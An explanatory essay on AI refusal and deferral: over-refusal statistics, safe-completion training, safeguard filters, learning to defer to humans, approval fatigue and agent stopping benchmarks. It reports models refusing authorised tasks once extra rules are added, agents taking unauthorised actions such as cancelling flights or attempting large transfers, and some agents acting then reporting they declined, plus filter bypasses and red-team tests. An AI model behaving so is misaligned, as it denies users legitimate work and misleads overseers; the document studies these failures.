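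On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 helped with harmful requests about equally often, but Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless ones, so it is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, however one weighs the two errors. Opus 5 is harder to compare with Fable 5 because it refused slightly fewer harmless requests but helped with about three times as many harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a similar tradeoff in tests of AI agents. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped most often with acceptable security tasks and refused malicious ones least often.

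Anthropic grades responses to harmful requests strictly. Without a system prompt, most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose but explained how to make injecting safer. Many of the responses that counted as failures discouraged drug use, and a harm-reduction worker might consider some of them good answers.

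A model can also respond well to single prompts but do worse in longer conversations. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.3% of single prompts that posed a risk of suicide or self-harm, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% (±14 points) of longer conversations on the subject. On claude.ai, it did so in 94% of the longer conversations. The longer test is more demanding because one poor reply is enough to fail it.

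The over-refusal rates in the table also leave out the separate filters that Anthropic runs alongside its models. Fable 5 on its own refused only 0.01% of the harmless prompts, but Anthropic launched it in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. A biologist could not have learned this from the over-refusal rate. At the launch, Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If they were triggered in 4% of sessions and one session in 10,000 was harmful, at most one in 400 of the affected sessions would have been harmful.

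### Safe answers in place of yes or no

A system that can only comply or refuse has to guess what the user intends. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks compound. OpenAI's o3 model answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded more suspicious. If the danger lies in the information itself, at least one of these decisions must be wrong.

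OpenAI introduced *safe-completions* with GPT-5 in August 2025. This method trains a model to judge whether its answer would be safe, with less weight on the user's apparent intent. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply for helpfulness *h* and safety *s*, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

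$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a request has both legitimate and harmful uses, and the possible replies have these scores:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The general explanation earns the most. If even that would be unsafe, the best choice is a refusal that offers alternatives.

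One drawback of multiplying the scores is that the reward can't fall below 0, so a catastrophic answer scores the same as a less serious one that also gets a safety score of 0. Suppose a model isn't sure whether full instructions would count as safe. If they have a 70% chance of scoring 1 for safety and a 30% chance of scoring 0, they earn 0.7 on average. That is more than the general explanation earns, however terrible the harm would be in the other 30% of cases. A negative reward for the worst answers would fix this. The model also learns OpenAI's written safety policy before this stage, which should reduce its uncertainty about what counts as safe.

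OpenAI also changed its policy from refusing requests that look too much like requests for advice on wrongdoing to refusing when the response would make a harmful act materially easier. A model may, for instance, give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods. Intent still matters, so the model should refuse even general information if the user says they want to hurt someone.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completions on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. The two models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in safety training. The version trained with safe-completions was safer when intent was unclear and about as safe overall on malicious prompts, although it was slightly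 less safe on those about illegal activity.

On malicious prompts, the smaller model's helpfulness score rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. The score covers only safe replies. A bare refusal gets 1 point, safety advice gets 2 and a useful alternative gets 3, so much of the increase could come from refusals that include advice or an alternative.

Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy also compared the two versions of the smaller model on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, compared with 87% of the replies from the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's reply more helpful in 30%. Safe-completion training therefore seems to improve the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness, not just move the threshold for refusing.

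The remaining failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders judged 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. An error rate that counts every unsafe reply equally would not show this improvement.

Other methods change what a refusal contains without changing when the model refuses. For example, *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This can make over-refusal less of a problem for users, but isn't meant to make it less common. The paper contrasts this with SafeSteer, which steers a model's internal activity towards safe content instead of a refusal.

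Partial answers are harder to grade as successes or failures, so a model's error rate can depend on which ones its developer accepts as safe. Fable 5.1 refused the explicit request but gave advice on safer injecting. This resembles a safe-completion, but Anthropic's graders counted it as a failure. In its newer test of influence campaigns, Anthropic also counts partial help towards a harmful goal as harmful.

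### Passing flagged requests to a weaker model

When a filter flags a request to Fable, a less capable Claude model usually answers it instead. This is an unusual form of deferral, because the request goes to a model with less knowledge.

A filter can be stricter if it sends flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, because each false alarm then loses less value. Suppose a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless request, so the filter should flag requests with more than a 0.1% chance of harm. If the weaker model provides 80% of the value of the original answer and can't help with the harmful use, a false alarm loses only a fifth as much value as a refusal would, and the best threshold falls to about 0.02%.

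Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says it was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After Amazon researchers found a way past the cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new version that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

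Anthropic first released Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter and later narrowed it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Biologists therefore bore most of the burden of giving everyone else earlier access. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally flags dangerous content but gives no detection rate, so some of the reduction may come from the filter being more lenient rather than more accurate.

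Even after the update, Fable 5 passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Security specialists face a similar loss with Fable 5.1. In tests of cybersecurity skills, its filter flagged requests so consistently that the model performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when a request is flagged.

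The safeguards also hinder people who work on neither subject. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them isolates the effect of the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards flagging tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If the weaker model completed some of the flagged tasks, the safeguards must have affected more tasks than the gap suggests.

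### Different safeguards for different users

Developers can also apply different filters to different users. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that the two differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos, mainly in those two fields.

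A system can treat users differently while giving the same weight to harm. Suppose a question about growing a virus has a 0.2% chance of leading to harm when it comes from the general public and a 0.002% chance when it comes from an approved laboratory. If the system refuses requests with more than a 0.1% chance of harm, it should refuse the public and answer the laboratory. Refusing the laboratory is also worse than refusing the public because it may delay a vaccine, which is another reason for a more lenient filter for the laboratory.

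A developer that verifies users has to count mistakes in the approval process as well as mistakes in the filter. If it wrongly approves a malicious organisation, the more permissive filter may let through many harmful requests from that organisation. If it rejects a legitimate researcher, or the researcher never applies, the researcher still faces every false alarm from the stricter filter.

A filter can also use the task as a clue to who is asking. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for weaknesses in source code, which defenders usually have. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers more often have to work without the source code. Some people have harmless reasons for examining compiled programs, as Anthropic acknowledges, so this rule produces false alarms even when the filter applies it perfectly.

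### How far the comparison with factual answers holds

Refusals and factual abstentions both depend on a score and a threshold, but three differences limit how much of the theory carries over.

People who ask factual questions seldom try to get a wrong answer, but people who want harmful help may try repeatedly to get past a filter. If a filter missed 5% of harmful requests and attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a filter may block all of them, but the error rate per request can still be lower than the share of attackers who eventually succeed. Statistical guarantees that assume new cases resemble the calibration examples also fail when people choose requests to defeat the filter.

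Tests with deliberate attackers are therefore more informative. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, using 100 harmful questions and 100 whose answers could be used for good or harm. The attacker obtained useful information on only two questions, both from the second group, though a different attacker might do better.

Rare, extreme harms are also hard to test for, because a test may never include the case that matters most. To be 95% confident that a system gives catastrophic help less than once in a million requests, a tester would need about three million representative requests with no failures. Even then, the result would not cover attackers whose requests differ from those in the test. Developers therefore have to rely partly on their judgment of how bad a failure could be, and a small change in that judgment can move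 the refusal threshold a long way.

The most basic difference is that an answer can be harmful because it is correct. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. The same accurate instructions could help a vaccine researcher or someone developing a weapon. A filter based on the model's confidence in its answer would withhold unreliable instructions and release reliable ones. Greater capability also makes each missed request more dangerous. If a model learns more biology while its filter still misses 5% of harmful requests, the expected harm rises.

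## When should a decision be passed to a human?

A system should pass a decision to a human when the human is more likely to get it right, by a wide enough margin to justify the review. The system's low confidence isn't enough reason to do so, because the human may find the same case just as hard.

### The deferral rule

Suppose an error costs *C*, whoever makes it, and a human review costs *k*. If the system's chance of being right is *p*, deciding the case itself costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average. If the human's chance is *h*, deferring costs (1 − *h*)*C* + *k*. Deferring is cheaper when

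$$h - p > \frac{k}{C}$$

If an error costs 1,000 and a review costs 20, passing a decision to a human is worthwhile only when the human is more than two percentage points more likely than the system to be right. Take an insurance claim that a human assessor would get right 95% of the time. A system with a 90% chance of being right should defer, because deciding costs 100 on average and deferring costs 70. If its chance is 94%, it should decide, because the average cost of deciding falls to 60.

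If the system and the assessor each have a 60% chance of being right, deferring wastes the price of a review. The system should defer even when it is 96% sure if the assessor would be right 99% of the time. A fixed confidence threshold is correct only when the human is equally accurate on every case. For a human who never errs, the threshold in this example would be 98%.

Whether to pass a decision to a human should depend on the human's accuracy on that case, not their average accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, simulated a typical person labelling small photographs by sampling from real people's answers. The simulated person was right on 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses. If the human must be at least two points more accurate to justify passing on a decision, a system that is 93% sure of its label should send the horse to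 the human but label the cat itself.

### Learning to defer

A system can estimate *h* from a record of the human's past decisions. The simplest method trains one model to do the task and another to predict when the human is right, then compares their confidences. *Learning to defer* usually means training the system and its hand-over rule together. Mozannar and Sontag do this by adding "defer" to the list of labels that a classifier can choose. For a training example with correct label *y* and human decision *m*, the classifier minimises

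$$-\log q_y - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

where *q* is the probability that the classifier gives to each option. The first term rewards the correct label. The second rewards deferring, but only on examples that the human got right. Suppose the best label has a 70% chance of being correct and the human has an 80% chance. With ideal training, the classifier gives that label 0.7/1.8, or 39%, and gives deferring 0.8/1.8, or 44%, so it defers. Choosing the largest option is therefore the deferral rule with free reviews, and the method can also include a price for each review.

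On the photographs, joint training gave a combined accuracy of 96.3%, and the system decided 52% of the cases itself. Training the two models separately gave 95.1%, and the system decided 79%. For every 100 photographs, joint training avoided 1.2 more errors but needed about 28 more reviews, or 23 per error avoided. Joint training is the better choice if avoiding an error is worth more than 23 reviews. The simulated person working alone scored 95.2%, so separate training saved labour without improving accuracy.

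Combining a system with a human can also make the result less fair than either alone. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag compared how often harmless tweets were wrongly flagged when they were in African-American English and when they were not. The gap was about 23 percentage points for the classifier and 3 for a simulated reviewer, but 45 for the two combined by the separate method. With a different simulated reviewer, who made more mistakes on tweets not in African-American English, the combined gap was only 15 points. Testing the system and the reviewers separately would not have revealed either combined gap.

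### Why the most accurate system may not be the best partner

Suppose a radiologist and a system share 100 scans, of which 60 are routine and 40 unusual. The hospital can choose between two systems:

| | Right on routine scans | Right on unusual scans | Total right alone | Total right with the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95% | 60% | 81 | – |
| System A | 90% | 70% | 82 | 85 |
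| System B | 60% | 90% | 72 | 93 |

In both pairings, the radiologist takes the routine scans and the system takes the unusual ones. System A is more accurate alone, but it is largely good at the same scans as the radiologist. System B works better with the radiologist because it is good at the scans the radiologist finds hard. A developer who trains for average accuracy and adds the hand-over rule later would end up with System A.

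The possible loss from training the classifier and the hand-over rule separately shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible, because a flexible classifier can learn some cases without giving up accuracy on others. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on this loss for tasks with two labels. In the worst case, separate training adds at least 1/(*d* + 1) to the combined error rate, where *d* measures the complexity of the patterns the classifier can represent. That is ten percentage points when *d* is 9 and 0.1 points when *d* is 999. The loss is at most the complexity of the hand-over rule divided by *d*.

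Separate training can also use more data, because the classifier can learn from examples the human never saw, whereas joint training needs the human's decision on every example. Adjusting only the hand-over rule of a large pretrained model may therefore sacrifice little accuracy, although these proofs assume ideal training and don't measure the loss for any real language model.

The best person to ask can also depend on what information they receive. Suppose a specialist is right 92% of the time with or without a patient's full file, and a generalist is right 88% of the time without it and 96% with it. If the penalty is 1,000 for an error and 30 for retrieving the file, the expected penalty is 80 for the specialist without the file and 70 for the generalist with it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to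 choose the expert and the information together. On a fact-checking task, its method had an average penalty of 0.576, compared with 0.584 for an older method that also chose both together. The gain is small, and the "experts" were other models, so the result provides little evidence about human reviewers.

### How people respond when a system abstains

Researchers usually estimate the value of deferral from decisions that people made without any AI. This assumes people behave the same way when they know a system has declined the case.

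Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Their system had to detect whether an animal was present, and it deferred on about 1% of images. By their estimate, this would cut a month's checking from 302 hours to about three. They then showed 80 of the deferred images to 198 people, with one of four messages:

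- With no message, people were right 58.4% of the time.
- When told only that the AI had deferred, they were right 61.9% of the time.
- Seeing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy, on average, from 60.2% to 57.8%, whether or not the message also mentioned deferral.
- On images that the AI had got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% under the other messages.

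The researchers suggest that people who knew the AI had deferred expected a hard image and concentrated more. The experiment also shows why average accuracy is a poor estimate of *h*. Individual volunteers in the original wildlife project were right on about 96% of images, compared with 58.4% in this study. The participants were different people, and the researchers deliberately included many images that the AI got wrong, but the deferred images were evidently hard for people too.

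Doctors reacted less helpfully in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), which gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Such failure has three common causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient may have several at once. One group saw all the AI's predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some predictions, nearly all of which were wrong. The table covers only the conditions whose predictions were withheld from the second group.

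| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Mostly wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Those predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the bad predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Their chance of treating a condition that needed treatment fell from 69% with no AI to 58% after a deferral, a much larger change than the two-point margin in the insurance example. Some clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions shown for other conditions may also have distracted them.

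The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference from that baseline. It can't explain the difference between the two AI groups, because Jabbour and colleagues assigned those at random. Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, misses rose by 2 percentage points after a deferral, compared with 13 among those who hadn't. The study wasn't large enough to test that difference formally, and the clinicians who had used the tools were also older and more often physicians.

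In the wildlife study, the AI deferred on the whole decision, while in the hospital cases it deferred on one condition and still showed its predictions for others. An organisation that plans to defer cases should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy with the screen and wording they will see.

### Automatic judges that decline to judge

Developers use language models as judges to compare pairs of answers, so they can rank models and produce training data. A judge can also defer to people, and how often it does so determines how much of this oversight they have to do themselves. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* estimates that repeating its 2025 consistency checks with human experts would take about 100 days and cost $82,000.

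In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let an AI judge decide only when people would probably agree with it. They estimate the chance of agreement by prompting the judge several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaging the results. If the estimate is too low, a stronger and more expensive model takes over. If the strongest model is also unsure, the comparison stays unjudged. The method escalates only to other models, so a developer who needs every comparison judged still has to find people to judge the rest.

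On real chatbot conversations, GPT-4's judgments matched people's preferences about 78% of the time when it judged every pair. With a target of 85% agreement, the chain of judges covered 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of random trials. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those judgments, and weaker models made the rest. This version prompted each judge five times, so it cost nearly three times as much as prompting GPT-4 once for every pair. Prompting each judge once reduced coverage only to 60.9% and cost about a third less than GPT-4 alone.

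People also disagreed more about the pairs the judges abstained on. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority's preference on those pairs, compared with 90.2% on the pairs the judges decided. The confidence score therefore identifies pairs that are debatable. But on these pairs, one human reviewer adds less than the reviewer's overall accuracy suggests, so a developer may need several opinions per pair.

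*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) addresses AI judges' tendency to favour an answer because of its position, which can make them confidently wrong. The method shows the judge the two answers in both orders and averages its preferences. If the judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first but 50% when it comes second, the average is 70%, and the judge is less likely to decide. The method then sets a threshold that limits the average error rate among accepted judgments.

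On MT-Bench, a set of questions for chat assistants, the four judges covered between 25% and 54% of comparisons when their error rate was limited to 10%. Without abstaining, they were wrong on 22% to 27%. The judge with the highest coverage, Llama-3.1-70B, would leave about 457 of every 1,000 comparisons to people and make about 53 errors on the rest. On RewardBench, an easier set for these judges, coverage ranged from 59% to 98%.

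If experts can't label every item an LLM judge is unsure about, they should start with the items where their labels will add the most information. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the judge's uncertainty about what experts think from real disagreement among the experts. If 50 experts have already split evenly on an item, another label changes little, even though the next expert's answer is as uncertain as it can be. For an item with no labels, two or three may be enough to settle it.

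Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, with experts available for a tenth of the pairs. Choosing pairs for the experts by the judge's ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when choosing by its total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, which is too close to 15.0 to distinguish the two methods. On this data, a developer could get most of the benefit by counting labels.

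### Approval fatigue

The deferral rule treats the human's accuracy as fixed, but reviewers may become less careful as cases pile up. Each additional case then has a hidden cost, because it lowers accuracy on all the others. If a reviewer already has *n* cases and one more lowers accuracy on each by *s*, the rule becomes

$$h - p > \frac{k}{C} + ns$$

If one more escalation lowers reviewers' accuracy by 0.05 percentage points on each of 100 cases, the required margin rises from two points to seven. A system that ignores this effect will escalate too many cases and make its reviewers less accurate.

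The most direct evidence comes from programming agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, used to ask users by default to approve commands before running them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. An automatic check that uses a language model to review each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

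Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The testers also blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it to explain why the check was becoming the default. The testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have read less carefully than people whose files were. The planted commands were also obviously dangerous, so the check may have caught them more easily than it would catch the unclear cases that arise in real work. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the check blocked safe commands in the study. It also doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, so the fall from 17% to 5% could partly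 reflect differences between people with short and long sessions.

Figures from ordinary use fit the same explanation but don't prove it. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. A perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe, and people may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they noticed a danger. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with a long series of small ones. Some users also avoid the prompts by changing their permission settings.

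Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the sessions.

### A check in two stages

The automatic check also has a tradeoff between interrupting safe work and missing dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures from March 2026 for a two-stage version. As in the cybersecurity filter for Fable 5.1, the second stage examines only what the first flags. In auto mode, the first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, and the second reasons step by step.

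| | Safe actions blocked, among 10,000 real actions | Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases | Data leaks missed, among 1,000 artificial cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions, so adding it reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action. It is worth adding if missing a dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm.

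In each of the 52 real cases, an overeager agent had taken a step the user hadn't authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The miss rate was much higher in an outside test on ambiguous tasks.

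The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, although the agent may also ask for help sooner. Most false alarms therefore lead the agent to try again without interrupting the user, which makes a stricter check practical.

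Anthropic accepts that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually examines every command, and it recommends manual review for high-stakes changes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes how Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, uses the check for most tasks but verifies each action by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. The deferral rule supports this division because, when an error would be serious, even a small gain in accuracy justifies a review. Reviewing only a few sessions by hand also makes it easier to stay attentive.

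## When should an agent stop, ask or give up?

An agent should stop when the likely gain from continuing no longer outweighs the resources it would still use and the damage it may do. It should check or ask first when an answer is easy to get and a mistake would be serious. An agent makes this choice at every step, with new evidence each time, whereas a model that answers a question makes it only once.

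Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task, it succeeds only about 61% of the time. Once it has confirmed that the first 25 steps are correct, its chance of success rises to about 78%. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never repairs one. Real agents repair some mistakes, but one wrong assumption can also cause others. *Designing for Doubt* points out that an agent that guesses at step two builds the later steps on that guess, usually without recording that it was a guess.

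### A stopping rule

Suppose finishing a task is worth *V*, failing does damage *D*, and the remaining work costs *c*. If the chance of success is *p* and stopping is worth 0, the agent should continue while

$$pV > (1-p)D + c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{D+c}{V+D}$$

With *V* = 100 and *c* = 10, the agent needs at least a 40% chance of success to justify continuing if failure does *D* = 50 points of damage, and a 91% chance if *D* = 900. When *c* = 0, this threshold is the same as in Chow's rule with an error penalty of *D*/*V*.

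The cost *c* includes only work still to come. Suppose *D* is 50 and the agent has a 50% chance of success. Continuing gains 15 points on average, whether the agent has spent 5 points on the task so far or 500. If its chance then falls to 30%, continuing loses 15 points on average and the agent should give up, however much work it has already done.

When *D* is 900, an agent that gets 99% of steps right reaches a 91% chance of success only if nine or fewer steps remain. An agent can often still start long tasks with serious risks, because the damage usually comes from a few particular steps and it can do the safe ones first.

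### Checking before an irreversible step

Suppose an agent has to cancel a flight and rebook the passenger on a later one, which has a 60% chance of having a suitable seat. Rebooking the passenger earns 100 points, and attempting it subtracts 10. Leaving the passenger without a flight subtracts 900, and looking for a seat before cancelling subtracts 5.

| What the agent does | Average result |
|---|---|
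| Cancels, then tries to rebook | −310 |
| Leaves the booking alone | 0 |
| Looks for a seat, and cancels only if there is one | 49 |

Under the stopping rule, an agent that considers only the first two options should leave the booking alone. Looking first is better than either option because it avoids the damage and keeps most of the gain.

The agent also has to apply the rule before it cancels, while stopping still leaves things as they were. Once it has cancelled, stopping leaves the passenger stranded, at a loss of 900, so continuing is worthwhile at any chance of success above 1%. An agent that first considers stopping after the irreversible step will therefore nearly always find that it should continue.

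Asking the user is another way to gather information. *Designing for Doubt* describes a user who tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a bonus, without saying which Sarah, how much or why. Suppose the only doubt is between two Sarahs, and paying the wrong one does 50 points of damage. With the other values unchanged, guessing gains 15 points on average. Asking first gains 85, after deducting 5 points for the question. If the user won't reply until tomorrow and the delay takes off another 80 points, asking gains only 5, so the agent should guess. In practice, agents tend to ask too little. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents made up missing details instead of asking for them.

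### Do agents notice when they should not act?

AgentAbstain, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments with working tools. Each pair has a sound task and a flawed version with a single change to the request, the tools or the environment, which gives the agent a reason not to act. When the flawed version involves an action, such as a payment, the agent passes only if it does not take the action and also declines or asks for clarification.

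An agent that always acts or always refuses fails one task in every pair, so it scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability *q* passes a share *q*(1 − *q*) of the pairs, which is at most 25%. To do better, an agent has to distinguish between the two versions.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models passed fewer than half. The table gives averages over all 17, calculated from the results for each model.

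| Reason not to act | When the agent can notice it | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| The available tools can't do the task | Before acting | 67% |
| An essential tool fails | During the task | 56% |
| A risk comes to light | During the task | 55% |
| The request leaves out a necessary detail | Before acting | 51% |
| The request is ambiguous | Before acting | 39% |
| The action has unusually serious consequences | Before acting | 36% |
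| The request contradicts itself | Before acting | 33% |
| Sources of information disagree | During the task | 28% |

Agents were best at recognising that they lacked the means to do something. They were much worse at noticing contradictions, which don't stop them from continuing. In one task, a file's details gave its version as 2024, but the official register gave 2025. An agent could write the requested briefing without resolving the difference.

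Two models with the same overall score can suit different work. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4% of the pairs, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini passed 90.5% of the sound tasks and 65.4% of the flawed ones, while Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0%. If one task in ten is flawed, then over 1,000 tasks Gemini would mishandle about 86 sound tasks and 35 flawed ones, while Opus would mishandle about 212 sound tasks and 21 flawed ones. Opus is then the better choice only if mishandling a flawed task is more than about nine times as bad as mishandling a sound one.

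The stopping rule requires more caution when a mistake would do more damage, but the models showed little sign of this. They correctly abstained on 58.5% of flawed tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of those that only asked for information. The reasons for abstaining may have been harder to spot in one group than in the other, but an agent that considered the damage should have been clearly more careful with tasks that involved changing something.

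Failures on the flawed tasks also differed in how much harm they could do. In 17.8% of runs, the agent took no forbidden action but didn't explain that it was declining, so the user might not have known that anything was wrong. In 19.7%, it went ahead. In another 2.6%, it acted and then reported that it had declined, which could keep the user from repairing the damage in time. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

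When the reason for stopping emerged during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already shown the agent that reason. More searching wouldn't have helped in those cases, because the agent didn't act on what it had found.

Being good at completing tasks doesn't seem to make a model good at knowing when to stop. A model that passed the sound version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to pass the flawed version. Liu and colleagues also report that newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by abstaining better, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining. The evidence on Gemini is weak because it comes from only two models, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, which differ in size as well as age. All 17 models tested date from spring 2026 or earlier, so current agents may do better.

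A concurrent study by Luo, Wen and Wang adapts three existing tests so that some tasks are impossible. According to Liu and colleagues, it measures both whether agents stop and how quickly. AgentAbstain doesn't score speed, which matters because an agent that gives up after 200 useless steps has already wasted most of the computation that stopping should save.

### Instructions and checkpoints

The simplest way to make an agent more careful is to tell it to pause when something is missing. *Designing for Doubt* compares such instructions with a checkpoint, a separate program that examines each action before the agent can carry it out. The checkpoint looks for three kinds of gap, each with its own remedy:

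- If a required detail is missing, the agent asks the user for that detail.
- If the agent can't confirm the current state of the system, it checks again a limited number of times, then hands the task to a person.
- If the user hasn't clearly approved a serious action, the agent states exactly what it is about to do and asks for approval. A separate language model judges whether the user has already given it.

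The test had 120 scenarios in which the agent should pause and 24 in which the user had supplied everything necessary. Each cell shows the share of dangerous actions blocked, then the share of authorised tasks completed.

| Model | No added rules | Rules in the prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 79% | 83%, 4% | 90%, 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 29% | 76%, 8% | 90%, 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 46% | 82%, 63% | 91%, 92% |
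| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 92% | 63%, 83% | 88%, 75% |

GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 authorised tasks without the rules in its prompt, but only one with them. GPT-4o and the Claude models treated the rules as overriding the user's permission, so they kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more authorised tasks with the rules than without them. A company therefore can't predict the effect of such a prompt without testing it on its own model.

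The checkpoint improved both figures for every model except Llama, which completed four fewer authorised tasks. But the checkpoint's three checks match the three kinds of gap that the researchers built into the scenarios, so it should do less well against dangers that nobody anticipated. Someone also has to specify in advance which details each tool requires and which actions need approval, which is manageable for a payroll system with a few tools but much harder for an agent with hundreds. Approval requests protect the user only if the user reads them, and the testers of Claude Code mostly did not.

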